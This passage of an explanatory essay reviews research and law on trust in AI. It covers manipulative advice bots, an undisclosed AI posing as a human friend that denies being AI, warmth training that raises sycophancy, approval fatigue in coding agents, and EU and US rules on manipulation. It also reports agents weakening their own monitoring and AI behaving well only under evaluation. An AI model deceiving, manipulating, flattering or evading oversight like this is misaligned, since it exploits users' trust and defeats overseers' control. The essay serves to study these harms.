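People in these experiments also relied on AI they did not trust much. Among those who were told the correct answers, people whose AI had been wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average. Yet 61% adopted its answer to the fifth question, which they felt unsure about. They may have reasoned that poor advice was better than a guess, although advice that is always wrong is worse than guessing.

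Even with feedback, people could not tell whether this AI had made honest errors or had been instructed to argue for wrong answers. On a seven-point scale, they rated the first explanation 5.7 on average and the second, which was correct, 5.9. Devitt noted that a lapse of integrity usually damages trust more widely than a lapse of competence. People who mistake a lie for an error may therefore stop asking the chatbot about physics but continue to take its advice about money.

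### Telling people about the manipulation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought everyday advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions. Half used an ordinary chat window. For the other half, the interface began labelling the AI's manipulative tactics after its third reply and explaining what hidden aim each might serve.

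Participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points (on a scale from 0 to 100) towards the AI's aim without the labels, and 3.3 points with them. Their trust in the AI's good intentions averaged 5.02 out of 7 without the labels and 3.51 with them. The labels lowered ratings of the AI's ethics more than ratings of its capability, so they seem to have helped people notice a lack of integrity they would otherwise have missed. The experiment had no honest AI for comparison, so it can't show whether people trusted the unlabelled manipulative AI as much as they would have trusted an honest one.

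After the researchers revealed the hidden aim, trust in AI generally fell below its original level in both groups. In the conspiracy experiments, participants rated their trust before learning of any deception, and it had risen. These results suggest that being misled by an AI lowers people's trust only once they discover it.

The labels also depended on information that users don't normally have. Before each reply, the AI recorded the tactic it planned to use, and the interface displayed it. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately with each other, and an automated classifier hardly agreed with them.

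A general warning can reduce a chatbot's influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants before a conversation that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the models' influence on political attitudes by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no clear further difference.

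The warnings had no significant effect on trust in generative AI. The estimated reduction was 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, and the data make a reduction of more than about 2.4 points unlikely. People can therefore become more guarded in a particular conversation without trusting AI much less. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warnings also make people resist accurate information.

A warning about chatbots also does little to help people who think they are talking to a human. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants came to trust an AI over a week while thinking it was a person.

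## A week of texting with an undisclosed AI

*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gilad Gressel and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 22 people texted two new acquaintances every day for a week. They believed both were human, but one was an AI. On the seventh day, each acquaintance asked the participants to install a harmless app. This tests Devitt's fear more closely than a single persuasive conversation would, because the AI had several days to build trust before making use of it.

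Gressel and colleagues studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend someone by text for weeks or months, then steer them into a fake investment. They interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, many of them survivors of human trafficking. All 34 interviewed about AI said their operation used language models every day, though none described a scam that AI ran from start to finish.

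Thirty-two volunteers enrolled in the experiment through a university community and its networks, and ten withdrew before the end. The remaining 22 came from 12 countries and ranged in age from 18 to over 65. They thought the study was about how people form relationships online. They had to text each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. The human partners were university colleagues with six hours of training. Both partners followed the same broad plan for building a platonic friendship.

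### Ten people against four

At the end of the week, participants rated their trust in each partner. The table shows how much higher they rated the AI on average, measured in standard deviations of the difference between each person's two ratings. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if people really trusted both partners equally. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

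| Measure | AI's lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Felt connection | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Trust in online conversation | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| **Overall trust** | 0.64 | 0.007 |

(The paper labels these effect sizes *r*, but they match its p-values only as standardised differences.)

Participants were also more likely to do what the AI asked. Ten (46%) installed the app the AI recommended, while four (18%) installed the one the human recommended, a difference of only six people.

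Everyone received both requests, so the strength of this result depends on how many people installed both apps, which Gressel and colleagues don't report. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If no one installed both, the figure is 18%.

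The human and the AI also recommended different apps, each with its own pretext. The human suggested a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, which a few people might have preferred. Others might have installed a free app out of politeness or curiosity, without trusting the partner who suggested it.

### A good listener

The questions on emotional trust covered whether participants could talk freely to their partner, confide in them, and be sure that the partner would not use their hurt feelings against them. The questions on reliableness were about whether the partner would keep promises and turn up to a meeting. These are roughly what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence and integrity. No question covered ability, and the partners had no task on which it could be judged.

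A model of trust based only on competence would not explain most of what happened. One participant called the AI "a very good listener". Participants sent it between 70% and 80% of all their messages, so it may have gained trust through the amount of contact as well as its warmth. When it forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, people readily accepted a simple excuse.

A defender of Guo and Yang's model could argue that listening is a skill and count each considerate reply as a success, in which case the model might predict the rise in trust. But a record of good listening is weak evidence of whether an app is safe to install. People who relied on that record would be applying trust earned on one kind of task to another, which Lee and See would call a lack of specificity.

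The contrast between emotional trust and reliableness is less certain than it looks from the p-values. With only 22 participants, the AI's true lead could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 standard deviations for emotional trust, and from about zero to 0.8 for reliableness. These ranges overlap so much that the AI may have had a similar lead on both. The clearest result is that people came to feel safe confiding in the AI.

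That trust was induced, because the AI would have been just as attentive if the app had been malicious. Participants avoided harm only because the researchers had chosen a safe app.

### A suspicion and a plausible answer

One participant briefly became suspicious because the AI's answers were so kind. When the participant asked whether it was using AI to reply, the AI said it was typing between work projects, and the suspicion ended. After learning the truth, the participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

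The AI's answer should not have changed the participant's mind, because a busy person or an AI posing as one could have given it. A more direct question might not have helped either. Gressel and colleagues asked three models playing a human character five versions of the question, 20 times each, and the models did not disclose that they were AI in any of the 300 replies.

Yet when the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret oddities they had overlooked as obvious signs. This bias could explain why the signs seemed obvious afterwards, but not why so many people were right. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so participants must have had real evidence.

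They may have failed to act on it earlier because an AI seemed so unlikely. Suppose an AI is 20 times as likely as a person to write the messages a partner sends. Someone who initially saw a one-in-1,000 chance that the partner was an AI should raise her estimate only to about 2%. Once she knows that exactly one of her two partners is an AI, the same messages should make her 95% sure. A general warning would help less because it can't narrow the possibilities to two. If it raised her initial estimate to one in 100, the messages would raise it to about 17%.

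### Which way the limits point

Some features of the experiment probably exaggerated the AI's lead over the human partners. Others affected how much people trusted or complied with either kind of partner.

| Feature of the experiment | Effect on the AI's lead | Effect on trust or compliance in general |
|---|---|---|
| Trained colleagues stood in for scammers. | Inflates it if experienced scammers would have done better | Shrinks it for the human partners |
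| The two apps were different. | Could inflate or shrink it | Unclear |
| Daily contact was compulsory. | Shrinks it if people would otherwise have dropped the human first | Inflates it, because wary people could not just stop replying |
| The request was low-stakes. | Unclear | Inflates compliance compared with a request for money |
| Ten people withdrew. | Inflates it if those who disliked the AI were more likely to leave | Inflates it if less trusting people left |
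| The sample came from a university community. | Unclear | Shrinks it if these people were harder to deceive than typical victims |
| The experiment lasted a week. | Unclear | Shrinks it if trust would have kept growing |

The use of colleagues mainly affects the comparison with humans. They were texting as part of their normal work duties and didn't have a scammer's months of practice, so the experiment shows that an AI can do better than briefly trained people, but not that it can do better than criminals. Gressel et al. conclude more cautiously in their final section that language models "may match humans" at building emotional trust.

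The withdrawals matter more for the compliance rates. Gressel and colleagues say that people left because of the time commitment or a lack of interest, but some may have lost interest because they disliked their partners. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, compliance would have been 31% for the AI and 13% for the human.

Gressel and colleagues argue that AI could be even more dangerous to typical victims, who are probably less familiar with technology than the study's participants. This is plausible, especially because scammers look for people who seem lonely and trusting. But people who volunteer for a study about forming relationships online may also be unusually open to new friends, and they may assume that a university has vetted anyone it introduces.

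### Closeness without listening

A larger experiment supports the finding that an undisclosed AI can create a stronger bond than a person. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students in Germany answer a series of questions and read replies that appeared to come from a partner answering the same questions. Either people or an AI playing fictional students had written those replies in advance.

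Among participants who thought their partner was human, personal questions produced more closeness when the AI answered them (an average of 4.48 on a nine-point scale) than when a person did (3.85). Small talk produced no clear difference. The AI's answers to the personal questions disclosed more about feelings and relationships, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more.

The AI in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment could not listen to participants, because its answers existed before they wrote anything. Apparent openness may be enough to create closeness, even when the personal disclosures are invented. This complicates the idea that the texting AI won trust by being a good listener.

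Participants felt less close to their partner when told it was an AI, though closeness still grew during the exchange. Kleinert and colleagues also planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but dropped the analysis because 47% of participants transferred the maximum amount, leaving too little variation. Their experiment is therefore evidence about closeness, but it does not show that closeness makes people easier to exploit.

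### When people know it is a machine

Competence seems to matter more than warmth when people knowingly ask a chatbot for information or advice. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and competence across three levels each. The 58 people in this part of the study talked with it about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. Raising competence from the lowest level to the highest increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.6. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence had no clear effect on this.

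Warmth can be useless or counterproductive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in Britain to decide whether a fictional city should adopt a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. Adding greetings, praise and emojis to its messages did not increase trust, and made an otherwise neutral assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. People who rated the assistant's competence more highly were more likely to switch to its side, but emotional trust had no clear effect on decisions.

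These results don't contradict the texting experiment. Emojis and praise convey little warmth compared with a week of attention, and Yazan and colleagues found that people already rated the neutral assistant as fairly warm. The conversations also had different purposes. People judging a flood budget need an adviser who understands it, but when they confide in a new friend, they need to know that the friend won't exploit what they say. A deceptive partner can gain someone's trust as a friend before making a request as an adviser.

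### From a week to a month

A week is too short to show whether warmth keeps its appeal. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", a style that included humour, simulated emotion and claims about its own life.

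At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Averaged over the month, people found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful, but they felt about 10 points better understood by them and 6 points sadder when the conversations ended. They also scored nearly 3 points higher on a measure of reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice.

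These differences are modest, but they suggest that warmth can increase reliance even when people know they are talking to an AI and don't think it is more useful. The AI's appeal may have been near its peak during the seven-day experiment, but people would not necessarily have been less willing to act on its requests in a longer one. Attachment was strongest with versions that were only moderately relationship-seeking, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that an AI that goes further may put people off.

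The month of conversations did not clearly improve participants' emotional or social health. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a similar gap between how supportive a chatbot sounds and how much it helps. In a two-week experiment with 296 first-year students, texting another student every day reduced loneliness, but chatting with a supportive AI did no more good than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

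### The cost of training for warmth

The Oxford study of warm chatbots that Feedbagel reported is evidently Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models on answers rewritten in a warmer style. The paper's summary gives an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the error rate rose by an average of 7.4 points on ordinary questions and by 8.6 points on medical questions.

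The warm models were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Training three of the models to sound cold did not cause the same decline, which suggests that warmth was responsible rather than retraining in general.

The texting AI had instructions to be friendly but no special training for it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), a preprint of the same study, found that instructions to be warm also reduced accuracy, though the drop was smaller and less consistent than with training.

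Warmth training raised error rates most when users said they were sad. The warm models' error rate was then 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. Sad users may be especially glad of a warm reply and so less inclined to check whether it is true.

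## Consent given on induced trust

The people who installed the texting AI's app gave permission to someone they took for a friend. Consent normally makes an action legitimate, and Singh (2022) explains in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that it is the difference between borrowing and stealing. But only valid consent does this, and a system that has shaped a person's trust may also have shaped her reasons for agreeing.

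### What valid consent requires

Singh, a computer scientist, lists nine criteria for consent. A person must communicate her consent and give it freely. She must be mentally fit, pay attention and intend to agree. Her beliefs must be true and complete. She must meet any legal requirement, such as a minimum age. Whoever receives her consent must not have power over her or mislead her.

No patient knows everything about her operation, so "complete" can only mean knowing the facts that matter to her decision. She also doesn't need a good reason to trust the surgeon. She might choose him for his soothing voice and still give valid consent if he explained the risks and she understood them. Induced trust undermines consent only when it interferes with one of the conditions for valid consent.

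Induced trust can undermine consent by hiding what the person is agreeing to. If a holiday assistant favours hotels that pay for placement, a user who thinks she has agreed to a search for places she would like has not consented to what the assistant does.

A system can also exploit a weakness, including one it helped to create. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) observe that the law usually treats vulnerability as a fixed status, such as being a child. They cite DiPaola and Calo's argument that design can make people vulnerable. For example, a companion robot might become a lonely man's main source of company, then ask to record his conversations. He may fully understand the request and agree because he fears losing the robot's affection.

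Finally, a system or its maker can make refusal difficult. The parents of an autistic child who needs a therapy robot may have to accept the company's terms or go without. A robot's body can also make refusal difficult, as in Berzuk and colleagues' example of a robot that can hand someone an object but cannot take it back.

A company may not realise that its users' consent is invalid. Singh describes the philosopher Larry Alexander's distinction between wronging someone and being culpable for it. A company that acts without valid consent wrongs its users even if it sincerely believes they agreed, although it may not deserve blame.

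### Why information is not enough

Software companies often rely on "notice and choice", which means telling users what will happen to their data and asking them to agree. Singh objects that users can't work out how companies will combine and share their information, and can't negotiate the terms.

Berzuk and colleagues argue that even people who have the facts may not be able to act on them. They describe an experiment in which participants did dull tasks and knew they could stop at any time. When participants tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. They therefore propose two tests of consent. The first is congruence, or whether a person's understanding of the robot matches what it can do. A robot that closes its eyes but keeps watching through another camera fails this test. The second is autonomy, or whether the person can make their own decision. The robot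 in the experiment fails this test because it pressed people to continue when they tried to stop.

They also call social robots "fundamentally deceptive" because the robots display feelings they don't have. This seems too strong, since people can cry over a film character without believing the character is real. Their advice is more useful. They suggest that designers try to limit any false impression to things that have little bearing on the user's decision. An empty smile hardly matters when a robot offers to carry a tray, but it could matter a great deal when the robot asks someone to confide in it.

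*Invisible Influence* (Susser, 2019) is about influence that people do not notice. Customers in a cafeteria tend to choose whatever is at eye level. Susser imagines a cafeteria that rearranges itself for each customer, as many websites and apps already do. People also stop noticing a tool once they are used to it, as someone hammering looks at the nail and not the hammer.

One of Susser's examples is Uber, which used to show its drivers a map with colours for levels of demand and figures for the extra pay. In October 2015 it removed the figures but kept the colours. After months of accurate information, drivers had learned to head for the red areas for higher pay, and Uber could use that habit even though the app no longer showed how much they would earn.

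Susser defines manipulation as hidden influence, which excludes the robot that urged people to continue, because its pressure was obvious. Both kinds of influence can invalidate consent, but they need different remedies. Disclosure can expose hidden influence, while someone under open pressure needs an easy way to refuse. Beyond disclosure, Susser recommends that designers sometimes interrupt a smooth experience to show users how a system is influencing them, and that the law require designers to serve users' interests.

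### An assistant asks for access to a bank account

Suppose a software assistant has ordered a woman's groceries for six months and made two mistakes in 200 orders. It now asks for permission to pay all her bills from her bank account and mentions that it has completed 99% of its tasks correctly. Whether her consent is valid depends on three things.

The first is whether the record is representative. A record of grocery orders is little evidence that the assistant can recognise a fake invoice. The record would be representative if the 200 tasks had also included preparing bill payments for her approval, including some for suspicious invoices.

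The second is how the assistant asks. A plain request describes the access and makes it equally easy to say yes or no. A slanted request arrives late at night, just after a warning about an overdue bill. It has a large "Allow" button, hides the option to refuse in a menu, and appears again the next day if she declines. The assistant may have learned from her earlier answers that she agrees to more when she is tired.

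The third is whether she can check the record in a clear log of what the assistant has done.

| Record | Request | Can she check? | Is her consent valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | Plain | Yes | Yes |
| Representative | Plain | No | Yes, because what she believes about the record is true |
| Representative | Slanted | Yes | Only if she checks and can easily refuse |
| Representative | Slanted | No | Probably not |
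| Groceries only | Plain | Yes | Yes, if the log makes it obvious that the assistant has never paid a bill |
| Groceries only | Plain | No | No, because she has a false impression and no way to correct it |
| Groceries only | Slanted | Yes | No, unless she checks anyway and can easily refuse |
| Groceries only | Slanted | No | No |

The fourth row is the hardest to judge. The assistant is good at paying bills, and she might have agreed to a plain request too, in which case it seems fussy to call her consent invalid just because of a large button. But the company can't know whether she would have agreed, and it could easily have found out by asking her plainly.

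In the second row, her consent is valid only by luck, because she would have found the 99% figure just as persuasive if it had covered only groceries.

The sixth row involves no pressure and perhaps no bad intent. The assistant could fix the problem by telling her that it has never paid a bill before. If she still agreed, she would be knowingly taking a risk, which people are entitled to do. The assistant could also ask for less at first, such as permission to pay one electricity bill of up to £100, so that she could see how it does before deciding about the rest.

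### Approving requests out of habit

The assistant in this example asks once, but agents that write software may ask dozens of times a day, and people soon stop reading the requests. Claude Code, for example, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

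The testers also blocked dangerous commands less often as a session went on, stopping about 17% of them early but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who read them least. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would.

Real users also give standing permission. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. Sixty-two percent of users had either used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

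Much of this consent fails Singh's criteria because users give the requests too little attention. Good service is partly responsible, because users who see many harmless requests learn to expect that the next one will probably be harmless. But users still reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than an isolated command, and users probably see fewer plans than commands. This suggests that people would give more meaningful consent if agents asked them fewer and larger questions.

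Anthropic's solution was to ask users less often. In August 2026 it began to make "auto mode" the default on several plans, with an automated classifier that checks each action and blocks those that seem dangerous. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. This is much safer than relying on tired users, but it isn't a better form of consent, because the user no longer approves each action and instead agrees to let another program judge them. For that general permission to be valid, she should know that the classifier also makes mistakes.

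### Permission that spreads from robot to robot

Permission can also extend to things the person never considered. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) examines consent chain degradation, the gradual loss of meaning in a person's consent as one robot passes a task to another.

In one of Haklidir's examples, a resident tells a household robot to "keep the house tidy". That robot delegates the kitchen to a second robot and tells it to have a third dispose of expired items. Each robot's interpretation may be reasonable, but most people who ask for a tidy house don't expect a robot to throw away their belongings.

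Four features make the problem worse. Some physical actions can't be undone. The person may change her mind between giving consent and the action. Robots further along the chain don't have access to what she originally said or meant. And each robot has to interpret a vague instruction, so small errors can add up.

Haklidir worries that people will delegate to a robot because it seems competent, as participants did in Cantucci and colleagues' tower experiment, without considering how far their permission extends. Competence is a poor guide to how far it should extend, since a robot can be excellent at cleaning kitchens without being able to tell which old jars its owner wants to keep. The resident also can't judge the third robot, which she may never have seen at work, by her trust in the first.

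Haklidir proposes that robots keep a precise record of each permission, including the actions, places and times it covers. Unless the person says otherwise, they may not pass it on. The system also calculates a risk score, with every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. In a hospital example, the formula is:

Risk = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × delay + 0.2 × length of chain + 0.2 × ambiguity

A patient agrees to "daily care" from a robot nurse. Three hours later, the third robot in the chain is about to give her medication. With values of 0.6, 0.375, 0.6 and 0.3, the risk is 0.495, which is above the limit of 0.45, so the robot must ask for her consent again. Moving a pillow has a risk of 0.215, so the robot can do it without asking again.

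The weights are illustrative, and the score may not reflect what the patient agreed to. If only one hour had passed and the chain had only two robots, giving the same medication would score 0.405, which is under the limit. But the patient would be no more likely to have had medication in mind when she agreed to daily care. Haklidir's system also checks whether an action is on the list of things she has permitted, and an action's absence from that list is a better reason to ask her than its score. The system always requires new consent for actions that cannot be undone. However, people who have to approve too many requests may stop reading them.

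A single software agent can also treat its permission as broader than it is. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI's agents had twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

Haklidir reviewed four EU laws, including the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and found that none deals with how consent passes between agents. The AI Act does address manipulation.

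### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act proposed banning AI systems that used subliminal techniques, or exploited vulnerabilities due to age or disability, to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the draft misunderstood the threat. Subliminal messages are too faint or brief for people to perceive consciously, but there is no clear boundary between what people can't perceive and what they merely overlook. For example, an airline's website might preselect a seat that costs extra and put the free option in small print, where customers could see it but many would miss it. The draft also treated everyone outside the listed groups as able to resist manipulation. Cohen pointed out that machine learning can find when a particular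 person is vulnerable, such as when she is tired or anxious. And it would be hard to prove that a system had caused the harm.

The final Act went some way towards meeting these objections. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, legislators added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban, extended it to systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it, and included financial harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which appeared in February 2025, explain how to apply it. The ban covers anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system that meets three further conditions:

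- **Technique.** The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. "Purposefully" is misleading, because a system can learn such techniques in training without anyone wanting it to. One of the Commission's examples is a system that recognises when it is under evaluation and behaves well until the evaluation ends, much like Devitt's robot. Accidental errors by a chatbot generally don't count if the company has warned users and taken precautions, but this defence is weaker in sensitive areas such as health.
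- **Distorted decision.** The technique must substantially reduce people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. An informed decision requires an understanding of the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI might be influencing the person. Regulators normally consider the effect on an average person, but can consider a particular individual if the manipulation is highly personalised.
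- **Significant harm.** The decision must cause significant physical, psychological or financial harm, or be reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Because the penalties are so severe, the Commission says regulators should interpret the ban narrowly.

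Because the ban requires significant harm, it can fail to cover consent that is ethically invalid. If the assistant tricked its user into giving it access to her bank account and then paid every bill correctly, the ban would not apply, but her consent could still be invalid.

### Would the ban cover the texting experiment?

Gressel and colleagues' experiment would probably be exempt from the EU's AI Act, which does not apply to AI systems that exist solely for scientific research. The Commission specifically mentions research into how people respond to deceptive AI.

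But suppose a company used the same AI to recommend the same harmless app to the public. The technique would clearly be deceptive, since the AI posed as a human. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to commit fraud. An invented friend is a slightly different case, but the deception has the same purpose.

It is less certain that the AI distorted people's decisions. Ten people installed its app, but nobody tested how many would have done so if the AI had disclosed what it was. The company couldn't rely on this gap, though, because regulators need only show that the technique was likely to distort decisions.

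The case would fail for lack of significant harm. Installing a safe app does almost no harm, and the shock of learning that a friend was not real would probably not count as significant psychological harm. If the app emptied people's bank accounts, the ban would almost certainly apply, even if the conversations were identical.

A separate rule covers some of the cases that the ban misses, though criminals are unlikely to comply with it. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that since 2 August 2026, AI companies have had to make clear to consumers when they are dealing with a chatbot. This duty does not depend on harm, so a company that passed its chatbot off as a person could break the law even if the app was safe.

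### Enforcement in late 2026

National regulators enforce the manipulation ban, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The Commission has separate powers over the companies that make AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that the new rules cover. McNeil reports that its AI Office is adding 38 staff.

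The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules, which Euronews reported in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerned hacking rather than manipulation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, and adds that lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches that far. Evidence of manipulation would be much harder to find than evidence of a break-in, because it would have to show what someone would have decided without the AI.

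Other EU laws may be easier to use. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, even when they cause no significant harm. In August 2026 the EU added ChatGPT to the list of services that face greater scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

### The American approach

The United States has relied more on general consumer law. In 2023 Michael Atleson, a lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, warned companies against using AI to exploit "unearned human trust". In *The Luring Test*, he noted that people may trust a chatbot because machines seem impartial, or because it uses emojis and calls itself "I". Manipulation can be illegal if it leads people to act against their own goals. He also wrote that people should know whether they are talking to a machine and whether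 a company has paid for the AI's recommendation, which the holiday assistant does not disclose.

Under the FTC's general test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. Whether the injury was avoidable is a useful question for induced trust, because someone who could easily have checked an assistant's record had a better chance of avoiding the injury than someone who had only its friendly manner to go on. But *The Luring Test* was a staff member's blog post and created no new rules.

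Since then, most of the pressure has fallen on AI companions. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists settlements in five wrongful-death cases, a 67-page FTC complaint and a €5 million GDPR fine, all within 14 months. New York and Connecticut have passed laws that restrict companion chatbots, and a California law lets people sue the companies without waiting for a regulator to act.
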